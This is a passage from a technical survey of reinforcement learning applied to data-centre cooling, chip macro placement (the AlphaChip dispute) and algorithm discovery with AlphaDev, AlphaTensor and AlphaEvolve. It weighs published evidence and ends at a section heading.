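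The comparison with model predictive control is no clearer. Luo and colleagues prefer RL because predictive control needs someone to build and maintain a detailed physical model of each building. But Lazic and colleagues learned a usable model in three hours, and they also called the result RL. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant* (2022) reports that RL cut energy costs by 8% against a baseline, similar to the savings other researchers had reported for predictive control, and that it needed much less computation while running. Because those savings came from separate studies, they do not show which method would save more on the same plant.

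### Safety layers and operator override

An online model suits cooling better than it suits most of the systems described so far. BCOOLER had about a minute to make each decision, whereas a cache may have only nanoseconds. A bad decision also takes time to cause harm, because air and water heat up gradually.

Google's direct controller has eight safety mechanisms. It discards actions when its confidence in them is low, and checks the rest against limits that operators have set. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. Software monitors the result and, if the controller breaks a limit, switches smoothly to a neutral state so that the equipment does not change speed suddenly. Operators can end AI control at any time, and the older rules then take over.

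These protections reduce the savings. Gamble and Gao wrote that Google deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range and planned to widen it as the technology matured.

Trane's rules ran the plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch to give control to BCOOLER, the AI controller. Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action, and an operator then had to flip the switch again. Handing control back is fairly safe in a cooling plant because a bad set point doesn't corrupt records, as a faulty database component can. BCOOLER kept to its sensor limits about as well as Trane's rules did, and both sometimes broke limits that turned out to be too tight.

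### Use in 2025 and 2026

Meta has publicly reported the widest deployment. In 2024 it was extending its reinforcement-learning controller to existing data centres, and its *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) states that the approach has since been scaled to the fleet's air-cooled sites. The document repeats the pilot's savings but gives no savings figure for the fleet.

The extent of Google's use of learned cooling control is harder to establish. In 2018 its direct controller ran in "multiple" data centres. Latitude Media's *How Google's data centers are bending the efficiency curve*, an article that Google sponsored, mentions AI that fine-tunes cooling but not how much of the fleet uses it. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports an average PUE of 1.09 in 2025, but better buildings and servers also lower PUE, so the figure does not show that learned control is widespread.

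Google's recommendation system was at level 1 on the displacement scale. Google's direct controller and Meta's reached level 2 because they replaced the rules that choose set points. They did not reach level 3, because hand-built controllers still drive the fans and valves and enforce the limits. Zhan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most data centres still used conventional, hand-tuned controllers.

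### Liquid cooling

Air can no longer cool the most powerful AI chips efficiently, so most of Meta's newest AI data centres pump a water-glycol mixture through the servers in a closed loop. NVIDIA's Rubin servers cool every component with liquid and have no fans, according to the company's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. The liquid can enter at up to 45 °C, which is warmer than the outdoor air in most places, so large radiators can cool it without a chiller for most or all of the year.

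Cooling a building with warm liquid and radiators removes much of the waste that earlier controllers learned to reduce. Meta's RL system saves fan energy, and BCOOLER balanced chillers against cooling towers, but a building cooled this way has much less fan and chiller use to optimise. Changing the cooling hardware may therefore save more energy than improving the controller.

Cooling systems now have to respond faster, because thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds when a training job starts. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells AI control for data centres, reports that a PID controller reacts three to five minutes late because it responds only once the coolant has warmed. To allow for this delay, operators overcool the whole system. Phaidra's RL agent reads the power use of each rack, which rises before the coolant warms, and adjusts the cooling in under ten seconds.

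Jim Gao, who co-wrote both of Google's announcements, co-founded and runs Phaidra. In live tests on liquid-cooled NVIDIA systems, including some at the cloud company CoreWeave, Phaidra's agent reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned PID controllers. Phaidra and CoreWeave are now extending it across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet, and Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* lists NVIDIA, Applied Digital and AirTrunk among its other users. This is level 2 use, but the supplier is small, with roughly 90 employees in March 2026 according to GeekWire. According to *LC-Opt*, a benchmark for liquid-cooling control, most liquid-cooled systems still use fixed control logic.

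Phaidra's figure measures how much the agent reduced temperature spikes, not how much energy it saved. The agent would save energy only if operators trusted it enough to run warmer coolant. The test also combined a learned controller with an earlier warning signal, rack power, which a hand-built controller could use too. Comparing the two controllers with the same signal would show how much the learning adds.

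## Chip floorplanning and the AlphaChip dispute

A cooling controller can correct a bad set point five minutes later, but a chip's layout is permanent once the chip is manufactured. Engineers have weeks before then to compare candidates, so layout is well suited to offline search. In 2020 Google applied reinforcement learning to one part of the layout process. It later named the system AlphaChip and has used the system's layouts in several generations of its own AI chips. Since 2022, critics have argued that older methods produce better layouts with a small fraction of the computation.

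Engineers divide a large chip into blocks and lay out each one separately. A block contains standard cells, which are tiny circuits that each do a simple logical operation, and macros, which are much larger components, usually memories. A netlist records which components must be connected. Macro placement, the main step in floorplanning, gives each macro a position on the block's canvas. Software then fits the standard cells into the remaining space and routes the wires. Ariane, a small open-source processor that both sides have used as a test, has 133 macros and about 100,000 standard cells. Even if each macro could go in only 900 places, the macros could be arranged in more than 10³⁸⁰ ways.

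Designers judge the finished block by its power use, maximum clock speed and silicon area, together called power, performance and area (PPA). For performance they look at slack, the time a signal has to spare. A signal that must arrive within 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) but takes 1,080 has a slack of −80 picoseconds. If the only other late signals are late by 30 and 10 picoseconds, the block's worst negative slack is −80 and its total negative slack is −120. Timing is hard to predict before the wires are routed, because a handful of slow paths often determines it.

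### The proxy cost and simulated annealing

Routing a block takes far too long to repeat for every candidate layout, so Google's method steers by a proxy metric:

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

The wirelength term is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle around each group of connected components. For components at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 5), that is 3 + 5 = 8. Density measures how crowded the fullest parts of the canvas are, and congestion estimates where too many wires will need the same space. None of the three terms measures timing.

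Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, can minimise the same cost without any learning. It starts with a complete layout and makes a small change, such as swapping two macros or shifting one. It keeps every change that lowers the cost, and keeps a change that raises the cost with probability

e^(−increase in cost ÷ temperature)

where the temperature is a number that falls as the run goes on. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a study they had substantially rewritten by November 2025, start at a temperature of 0.005. A change that raises the cost by 0.005 then has a 37% chance of surviving. Once the temperature has dropped to 0.0005, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. The early tolerance lets the search escape from a mediocre layout that no single improvement could fix.

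### Google's method

Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published their method in the journal Nature in June 2021. It builds a layout from nothing instead of adjusting an existing one:

1. Software groups the standard cells into several hundred clusters and divides the canvas into a grid.
2. A neural network that reads the netlist as a graph places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid cell.
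3. When all the macros are in place, a simple physical model positions the clusters as if springs connected them.
4. The system computes the proxy cost, and the network receives the negative of that cost as its reward.
5. RL adjusts the network, which then builds more layouts.
6. A commercial tool takes the best macro positions, places the individual standard cells and routes the wires.

The network can apply what it learned on one block to the next, which annealing cannot do. Google pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 blocks from its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the company's AI chips, and then fine-tuned it on each new block. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on Ariane, an untrained network took 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained one reached in six.

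The Nature paper claimed that the method took less than six hours to produce layouts at least comparable to human ones on all key measures, including PPA. The team compared RL with human designers and with RePlAce, a free placement program from the University of California, San Diego, on five TPU blocks. Markov (2023) pointed out in *The False Dawn* that the six hours excluded pre-training. The comparison with annealing covered only the proxy cost, not the finished blocks. Google did not publish the TPU blocks, so nobody outside the company could rerun the main test.

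### The dispute inside Google

"Stronger Baselines", a critical paper by another group at Google that included the researcher Satrajit Chatterjee, gave annealing two more kinds of move, a better starting layout and as much computing as RL. It tested both methods on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM. By Markov's account, annealing usually reached a lower proxy cost than RL in less time, and pre-training made little difference. RePlAce also did much better when it received every standard cell separately, as its designers intended, instead of Google's clusters. On one IBM circuit, RePlAce's layout needed 27.5 units of wire, compared with 44.1 for the RL layout.

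Google declined to publish the paper. According to Goldie and colleagues, an independent committee within the company decided in February 2022 that the experiments did not support the conclusions. Goldie and colleagues also say they gave the committee short scripts with which RL beat the improved annealing. Both sides relied partly on unpublished TPU blocks, so outsiders cannot settle that part of the argument. The IBM circuits are public, and RL did badly on them.

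Chatterjee, whom Google fired in 2022, sued for wrongful termination under California's whistleblower laws. According to Communications of the ACM (2023), the amended complaint alleged that flaws in the method had biased the comparison towards RL and that a fair comparison gave "decidedly mixed" results. Chatterjee had also alleged fraud inside the company. Goldie and colleagues cite a court declaration in which a Google investigator says that Chatterjee suspected fraud but admitted having no evidence of it. The suit was still moving forward in August 2023, according to Markov.

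### The San Diego test and Markov's critique

Google released code for the method as Circuit Training in January 2022. The release left out the training data and the annealing program, and supplied two important functions only as compiled files, without source code. Andrew Kahng's group at UC San Diego spent months reconstructing what was missing, with help from Google engineers. Kahng had reviewed the Nature paper and written an admiring commentary published with it.

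In March 2023 the group reported that human experts and annealing beat RL in most of its tests. It had also noticed that the released code formed clusters using rough component positions from a commercial Synopsys tool, a step the Nature paper had not described. In the group's tests, better starting positions shortened the wires by up to 10%, so the commercial tool seemed to account for some of the method's performance.

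Markov, who had worked on chip layout for 25 years, combined the two sets of experiments in a long critique, released in June 2023 and reprinted in Communications of the ACM in November 2024. His strongest criticisms are that the Nature paper tested only five blocks, reported better timing although the objective it optimised ignores timing, and gave no statistical test although timing varies a lot between runs. In the San Diego data for one design, the standard deviation of total negative slack, a measure of timing, was 57% of its average.

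Markov also cited an open placement contest held in 2023. The organisers scored programs on 198 hidden designs, and the six best teams all used traditional methods without machine learning. This is weaker evidence because the score penalised slow programs and Google did not enter.

Several people in the dispute had a stake in the outcome. Markov works at Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Goldie and colleagues say Markov co-wrote "Stronger Baselines" but presented it as someone else's independent evaluation. Kahng's group built RePlAce. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean were defending their own work.

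### Nature's inquiry

Most of what is known about the inquiry comes from Goldie and colleagues. Nature added a note to the paper in September 2023 saying that its editors were investigating, and started a second round of peer review. In April 2024 an editor wrote to the team that "there is little that actually needs correcting" and proposed an addendum. Nature published the addendum in September 2024, removed the note, and has not retracted the paper. Kahng had meanwhile retracted his commentary on it. Markov attributes that retraction to the obstacles to replicating the work and to the results of the replication.

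The editors decided that the paper needed no correction, but that doesn't show that the method beats its rivals. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no one outside Google who had published a successful reproduction of the paper's claims.

Google released a pre-trained version of the network with the addendum but did not supply results on public benchmarks when Communications of the ACM asked for them. In the magazine's *Updates Spark Uproar*, Patrick Madden of Binghamton University averaged wirelength over 18 public designs. Google's method used 35% more wire than RePlAce, and annealing used 17% more. Madden's figures for Google came from the San Diego runs, which had not used pre-training, the first omission that Google's defenders pointed out.

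### Objections and answers

In November 2024, Goldie and colleagues published a reply in which they wrote that the San Diego group had not run the method as described in Nature, and listed several departures. Cheng and colleagues then redid their study to address each one, and the revised study went through two rounds of peer review.

Goldie and colleagues objected that the 2023 test left out pre-training, which they compared to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by a copy that had never seen a game. The San Diego group replied that Google had released neither the pre-training data nor a script for it. The updated study starts from Google's checkpoint, which was pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. Pre-training lowered the proxy cost by 8% to 15% on the two larger designs, wherever the versions with and without it both finished. The objection was therefore valid, but annealing still had the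 lower proxy cost in most cases.

The 2023 test used less computing power than the Nature paper, with 26 programs collecting experience instead of 512 and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. The updated study uses 256 collectors but still 8 processors. Google's team had written in an earlier paper that more collectors only speed up training, and had recommended the 8-processor setup. Goldie and colleagues' evidence for using more processors comes from an experiment that tested no more than 8.

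Goldie and colleagues say that Cheng and colleagues in San Diego stopped training too early on all four blocks for which they had published training curves. Cheng and colleagues doubled training from 200 to 400 rounds and restarted failed runs at least twice before giving up. On the one design that Google has published, their runs reached a lower proxy cost than Google's reference result, so it is hard to argue that they trained the system badly.

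**Old chip technology.** The 2023 designs used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, but Google works at 7 nanometres and below, where wires become congested sooner. Cheng and colleagues added 7-nanometre versions of all three designs, using an academic model of such a process, and converted Google's published 7-nanometre Ariane. None of these is a current commercial design, so this objection is only partly answered.

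Google's side was right about the starting positions. Goldie and colleagues removed them from a TPU block and saw no loss. The San Diego group got the same result in a new experiment on Ariane, contradicting the group's earlier result.

The updated study still leaves out DREAMPlace, a newer program that Google now uses and that Goldie and colleagues recommend for positioning the standard cells. Cheng and colleagues excluded it because they wanted to judge the 2021 claims, and because DREAMPlace already works well without RL. They did run a variant with DREAMPlace at a reviewer's suggestion, but the journal article omits the results.

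### Nine routed cases

The main experiment combined three designs with three manufacturing processes. Ariane is the smallest design, BlackParrot has 220 macros, and MemPool Group has 324 macros and more than 2.5 million standard cells. Cheng and colleagues placed the macros with each method, then used the same commercial software to place the standard cells, route the wires and measure the results.

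They also improved the annealing, which now runs 80 searches in parallel. It stops nine times to replace the other searches with copies of the best eight, an idea from 1994. It needs a quarter of the processor threads that the 2023 version used.

Annealing produced shorter wires than the RL checkpoint in seven of the nine cases and a lower proxy cost in six. RL did better on total negative slack, where Cheng and colleagues count six wins for it, though the figures in their results support at most five. Power differed by at most about 2%. Human experts beat the RL checkpoint on every final measure in five of the six cases with the larger designs. In the sixth, the human layout lost only on standard-cell area, by less than 0.1%.

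The results for BlackParrot at 45 nanometres show how little the proxy cost can say about the finished block:

| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wire | Power | Total negative slack | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, from Google's checkpoint | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 4,569 mW | −1,487 ns | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 4,512 mW | −3,013 ns | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 4,485 mW | −868 ns | 0.31 |
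| Cadence's commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 4,429 mW | −356 ns | 2.64 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 4,470 mW | −322 ns | n/a |

Annealing produced the best proxy cost but the worst timing, while the reverse was true of the human expert. Across 30 RL layouts of Ariane, Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.40 between proxy cost and routed wirelength, but only 0.09 between proxy cost and total negative slack, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Goldie and colleagues had answered the same criticism in 2024 by saying that proxies in machine learning are often only weakly correlated with the goal. This is true, but a weak correlation makes it harder to credit RL with the reported gains in timing.

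A win for annealing therefore shows that RL is a poor way to minimise the proxy cost, not that annealing designs better chips. For chip design, the comparison with Cadence's placer is more damaging to RL. The placer used the least wire of any method in eight of the nine cases, and 34% less than RL in one of them. Goldie and colleagues objected that it is secret software released after their work. Cheng and colleagues ran its 2019, 2020 and 2021 versions on Ariane at 7 nanometres, and even the 2019 version used 13% less wire than RL.

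The CPU-hours count each GPU as ten CPUs, the conversion used in the Nature paper. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, the RL run in the table would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36. Neither cost matters much to a company that spends millions on a chip, but an engineer who revises a block many times could care that RL took 64 hours and the commercial tool took 20 minutes.

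RL was also less predictable. With the same settings and random seed, one run could converge and another fail. Over nine runs of the untrained version on one Ariane design, total negative slack ranged from −60 to −355 nanoseconds. With annealing, it ranged from −37 to −141 over ten seeds, and rerunning a seed gave exactly the same result.

Goldie and colleagues had stressed that Google uses AlphaChip on blocks with hundreds of macros, and the addendum mentions more than 500. Cheng and colleagues therefore combined four copies of Google's Ariane into a design with 532 macros. RL failed to converge from scratch but succeeded from the pre-trained checkpoint, which is good evidence that pre-training helps RL handle larger blocks. The run from the checkpoint took 189 hours, while annealing took 10 hours and used 12% less wire.

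### What production use shows

Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in its production chips. Goldie and colleagues list 10 blocks laid out by AlphaChip in TPU v5e, 15 in v5p, 25 in Trillium and 7 in Axion, Google's general-purpose data centre processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the layouts used less wire than those of the company's own designers, and that the margin grew with each TPU generation. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital credits the two lead researchers with four TPU generations in *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*.

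The deployments are strong evidence that AlphaChip's layouts meet the standards of the engineers who depend on them. Markov suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts to support its research, but this is hard to believe. A bad layout in a TPU would harm Google far more than an embarrassing paper would, and Goldie and colleagues say that they took a long time to win the TPU team's trust. AlphaChip is therefore at level 2 on the displacement scale. It replaces one decision in the design of some blocks, while commercial software and engineers do the rest.

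The best evidence that AlphaChip also beats commercial tools is a blind test that Google ran in May 2020. Engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer by 13 to 4 with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1 with 4 ties. If the methods were equally good, AlphaChip would win at least 13 of 17 untied comparisons only about one time in 40. But Google has not released the layouts, and its software licences prevent it from naming the tools. Chatterjee alleged in his lawsuit that Google had got better results from commercial tools than from AlphaChip before it submitted the paper.

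Both camps may have measured correctly. AlphaChip is pre-trained on blocks from earlier TPU generations before it lays out new ones, and consecutive generations probably contain similar blocks. Markov notes that an earlier Google study found some gain from pre-training on previous versions of the same design, but no gain in quality from training on a varied set. A company that redesigns related blocks every year or two could therefore see a benefit that tests on public processors would miss. The San Diego group tried to imitate this by pre-training on altered copies of Ariane and got worse results than with Google's checkpoint, but altered copies may be a poor substitute for a real design history.

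Google could largely settle the matter by running strong annealing and current commercial placers on a few TPU blocks and publishing the final PPA. Until then, production use doesn't show whether a method that takes less compute would have done as well. Google DeepMind compares AlphaChip only with human layouts, and does not say whether its average covers every block or only those where engineers preferred AlphaChip. An average over only the preferred blocks would favour AlphaChip even if its layouts and the human ones were equally good overall. Google also does not say how many blocks each chip has, or how much engineers change a layout before they use it.

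MediaTek, a large chip designer, also adopted the method and told Google DeepMind that it had extended the method "in combination with the industry's best practices". MediaTek gave no figures, so RL's contribution cannot be separated from that of the other practices.

### Later placers and the 2026 contest

The companies that sell design software use RL mostly to tune inputs, such as the settings of a design flow. Slides from Synopsys (2025) list RL under optimisation and show AI searching over these inputs to reach target measures. This is a level 1 method because the hand-built tools still do the placing. Synopsys (2026) describes RL as the beginning of the company's work on AI, which then moved to generative models and later to agents.

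Researchers have continued to build RL placers, and the newer ones aim at the weak link that the dispute exposed. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, blame the reward. Most RL placers minimise wirelength, but human experts also think about how data flows through the block, how to deliver power and how to avoid awkward gaps between macros. Nobody has managed to write all of that down as a formula. Chen and colleagues therefore learned the reward from examples:

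1. They collected 50 layouts of one design, made with the help of a human expert.
2. They pretended that the expert had placed the macros one at a time, which turns each finished layout into a sequence of decisions.
3. They trained a model to give each expert decision a higher reward than the alternatives.
4. They trained an RL placer on that learned reward and applied the same reward to new designs.

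On a set of contest circuits from 2015, the better version reduced routed wirelength by an average of 5.4% and wire overflow in crowded areas by more than 70%, compared with an earlier reinforcement-learning placer. Another version matched the expert's choices almost perfectly on the design it had learned from, but much less well on a different design. On the designs that supplied the examples, the learned placers came close to the expert. These results give some support to the diagnosis, although the team did not report full power, performance and area (PPA) results for the 2015 circuits.

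Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DiversePlace*, accept that the proxy is flawed and try to work around it. Their RL placer collects several layouts with nearly the same wirelength but different macro arrangements, so that engineers can test each one further and keep the best. On one circuit, they found that the layout with the shortest wires was not always the least congested. They tested the method on eight benchmark circuits from 2005. Cheng and colleagues had criticized RL researchers for relying on old contest circuits like these and not reporting PPA after routing.

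An open contest in 2026 used Google's proxy cost as its first test. The software company Partcl and the trading firm Hudson River Trading asked entrants to place macros on 17 IBM circuits, with a limit of about an hour for each. Naveen Venkat's *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)* reports that the winning entry had an average cost of 0.9507. The entry generated starting layouts in several ways, including with a conventional placement program, and then improved the best ones through small changes, keeping a change only if the proxy cost fell. Logs from graphics processors show that it tried 11.7 million changes and kept about 2%. Venkat does not mention any use of RL.

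The winning method has more in common with simulated annealing than with AlphaChip, but the ranking is weak evidence about finished chips because it used the proxy cost. According to Partcl's *macro place challenge 2026*, the organisers allow for this by putting the seven best entries through full routing on designs that include one or two hidden ones, and by basing a $20,000 grand prize on timing and area, measured against the average of annealing and RePlAce.

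## Sorting and matrix multiplication: AlphaDev and AlphaTensor

DeepMind has applied RL to sorting with AlphaDev and to matrix multiplication with AlphaTensor. A computer can check a short sorting routine in a fraction of a second by running it on every possible ordering of its inputs, whereas evaluating a chip layout takes commercial software and many hours. Simple algebra can check a scheme for multiplying small matrices just as thoroughly. AlphaDev's sorting routines went into a C++ library with millions of users, but AlphaTensor's matrix schemes have had little use outside research.

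### Assembly code as a game

Assembly instructions are a processor's basic steps, such as copying or comparing numbers. Sorting software usually splits a long list into smaller and smaller pieces, then sorts the smallest with routines for three, four or five numbers. Those routines run so often that removing one instruction can be worthwhile.

Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, describe how AlphaDev writes such routines. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, and plays a game with one player:

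1. AlphaDev starts with an empty program.
2. On each turn, it receives the program so far and the contents of memory and of the processor's registers (its fastest storage slots) after that program has run on test inputs.
3. A neural network suggests promising instructions, a tree search looks several moves ahead, and AlphaDev adds one instruction.
4. The reward rises as more test outputs come out correctly sorted, and falls as the program gets longer or slower.
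5. The finished games become training data for the network.

Program length is a good proxy for speed in code without branches (instructions that jump to different places depending on a test), because the processor runs every instruction in order. For routines with branches, the team rewarded measured speed instead. Timing every program would have taken too long, so the network learned to predict running times, and AlphaDev measured fewer than 0.002% of its programs. Training took two days at most.

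| Routine | AlphaDev's instructions | Best human version |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 numbers | 17 | 18 |
| Exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 numbers | 42 | 46 |
| Up to 3 numbers | 21 | 33 |
| Up to 4 numbers | 37 | 66 |
| Up to 5 numbers | 63 | 115 |

The routines for "up to" a given length have branches, so the big savings in the lower half of the table are a poor guide to speed. When AlphaDev optimised those routines for speed, its versions took only 4% to 6% less time than the human ones.

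### The saved instruction

Suppose registers A, B and C hold 7, 5 and 2. The standard method first puts B and C in order, which gives 7, 2, 5. It then finishes the job with a spare register, S:

1. Compare A with C. Put the larger number in C and the smaller in S. Now C is 7 and S is 5.
2. Copy S into A. Now A is 5.
3. Compare S with B. If S is smaller, change nothing. Otherwise, move B's number into A and put S in B. The registers now hold 2, 5, 7.

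AlphaDev leaves out step 2. If S is not smaller than B, as here, step 3 overwrites A. If S is smaller than B, it is also smaller than the number that was in C, because B and C were already in order. S is then the number that started in A, and A still holds it. Dropping the copy therefore never changes the result, and it cuts the routine from 18 instructions to 17.

### Where the speed came from

The team translated its routines into C++, and Gelmi (2022) submitted them to libc++, the LLVM compiler project's standard C++ library, in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*. Mankowitz and colleagues report that sorting became up to 70% faster for lists of five numbers and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000.

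The five-number routine that went into the library has 43 instructions, 7% fewer than the best human version, and that saving cannot account for a 70% gain. But libc++ had not been using the best human version. Its old routines had branches, and a processor has to predict which way each branch will go. With randomly ordered numbers it often predicts wrong and has to discard work. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2015) had already shown that branch-free routines for short lists significantly speed up sorting libraries. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the branch-free code and the new trick, but most of the gain was probably available years earlier without any learning.

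AlphaDev also found a routine for decoding integers in Google's Protocol Buffers data format that was about three times as fast as the human-written one. It found a hash function for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes that was up to 30% faster, and Google added it to its open-source Abseil library in January 2023.

### Shorter and faster replies

Mankowitz and colleagues also wrote that no program shorter than 17 instructions could sort three numbers, which they had checked with a brute-force search over roughly 10³² programs that took more than three days. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, showed that the claim was wrong as published by presenting programs of 14 and 15 instructions. The 14-instruction program contains a loop, so the processor may run some instructions more than once. The 15-instruction program has no branches and looks up each number's final position in a small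 table. Neri used some processor instructions that were not available to AlphaDev, so 17 may still be the minimum under AlphaDev's rules.

Neri's third program is more damaging to AlphaDev's result because it is plain C++ that Neri calls straightforward and probably not new. It ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's routine, depending on the processor and compiler. Some compilers turn it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, so even among programs without branches, the shorter one is not always faster.

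The AlphaDev team also tested a conventional search, which makes random edits to a program and usually keeps the improvements, with at least as much computing as AlphaDev had. Starting from nothing, this search failed to find the best routines after trying as many as 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev needed at most 12 million. When it started from a good human routine, which an engineer improving a library would already have, it matched AlphaDev on sorting three, four and five numbers with less computing. On routines with branches, AlphaDev found faster code than the conventional search even when that search started from a human routine.

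### Still in the library

In a 2024 copy of LLVM's source code, the routine for sorting three numbers uses AlphaDev's trick once and the five-number routine uses it three times, which fits the savings of one and three instructions. The four-number routine uses five ordinary compare-and-swap steps because AlphaDev had found no improvement for it. The library uses the branch-free routines only for simple number types in ordinary ascending or descending order, and uses branching code for text or a custom order.

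LLVM's developers have kept changing the code around these routines. In October 2024, Klauser (2024), in *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*, restored a rewrite that the project had withdrawn because it appeared to slow down small inputs. The rewrite also fixed an earlier slowdown. A copy of LLVM's source stored in August 2026 still uses the trick to sort three numbers. The code could be somewhat older than the copy, but AlphaDev's contribution has very probably survived into 2026. It is a level 2 replacement because it replaced one routine inside a sorting function that people wrote.

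### Seven multiplications in place of eight

Matrix multiplication takes up much of the computing in scientific simulation and in neural networks. Each entry of the result combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. For two 2×2 matrices, a and b, the top-right entry is

c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

All four entries together take eight multiplications and four additions. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications, which Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out as follows:

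- p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

The entries of the result are sums and differences of these products. For example, c₁₂ = p₁ + p₂, because the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel.

Strassen's scheme needs 18 additions and subtractions, so it isn't worth using for single numbers on an ordinary processor, but it helps when the entries are themselves large matrices. Suppose two 1,000×1,000 matrices each consist of four 500×500 blocks. Multiplying two blocks takes 125 million multiplications and nearly as many additions, while adding two blocks takes only 250,000 additions. The scheme saves one block multiplication and requires 14 extra block additions, or 3.5 million operations. Each block multiplication can use the same scheme. If this is repeated down to single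 numbers, the work for n×n matrices grows as n^2.81 instead of n³, since 2.81 is the base-2 logarithm of 7.

### The record for 4×4 matrices

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications by the ordinary method and 7 × 7 = 49 by Strassen's scheme applied twice. DeepMind's AlphaTensor also used RL to play a one-player game, and in 2022 it found a scheme that takes 47. That scheme works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so it doesn't help with ordinary numbers.

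Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer soon improved on some of AlphaTensor's other results without a neural network. Their method, the flip graph, starts from a correct scheme and repeatedly replaces pairs of products with equivalent pairs. Suppose a scheme adds a × b to output c and a × b′ to output c′. It can instead add a × (b + b′) to c, add a × b′ to c′, and subtract a × b′ from c. The number of products stays the same, but after many replacements two products sometimes become similar enough to merge into one. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) used similar searches to lower the best known counts for several other matrix sizes.

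In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and revise programs, found a 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried 54 matrix sizes, matched the best known multiplication count on 38 and beat it on 14. The lectures call the 4×4 scheme the first of its kind, but Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic note that someone else had already announced a similar result.

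There was also a much older and simpler way to reach 48. In 1968, Shmuel Winograd used the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

Each of the 16 entries in the result needs two products of the first kind, which makes 32. The products x₁x₂ depend only on the rows of the first matrix, and the products y₁y₂ only on the columns of the second, so the scheme computes eight of each and reuses them, for a total of 48 products. However, the identity holds only if x₂y₂ equals y₂x₂, which is true of numbers but generally false of matrices, so Winograd's method can't work on blocks. AlphaEvolve's method can, which makes it the more important result.

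AlphaEvolve's scheme used complex numbers, a drawback for real matrices because one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones. Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed the complex numbers by changing the coordinates in which the matrices are written, which changes a scheme's coefficients but not its number of multiplications. Their version has only fractions as coefficients, so the 48-multiplication scheme now works for real numbers too.

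The record was still 48 multiplications in 2026. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) gives a proven lower bound of 34, so nobody knows whether 48 is the best possible. It also reports that a neural network trained from random starting points failed to find a 48-multiplication scheme in any of 400 attempts.

### The exponent

Applying the 48-multiplication scheme repeatedly gives work that grows as n^2.79, slightly more slowly than Strassen's n^2.81. Mathematicians have long known of methods with much smaller exponents, and in October 2026 OpenAI's AI proved that the exponent can be as low as 9/4. The original proof did not provide an algorithm, but *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) supplied explicit ones within weeks. In November,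 OpenAI released a preprint that puts the exponent at exactly 9/4, together with a partial machine-checked proof. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that if the proof holds, the long-standing conjecture that multiplying matrices takes hardly more work than writing down their entries is false.

The 9/4 bound is a major mathematical result, but it describes how the number of arithmetic operations grows as matrices become arbitrarily large. It leaves out the constant that multiplies n^(9/4), which could be enormous, so it does not imply a faster program for any matrix that people multiply today.

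### From multiplication counts to running time

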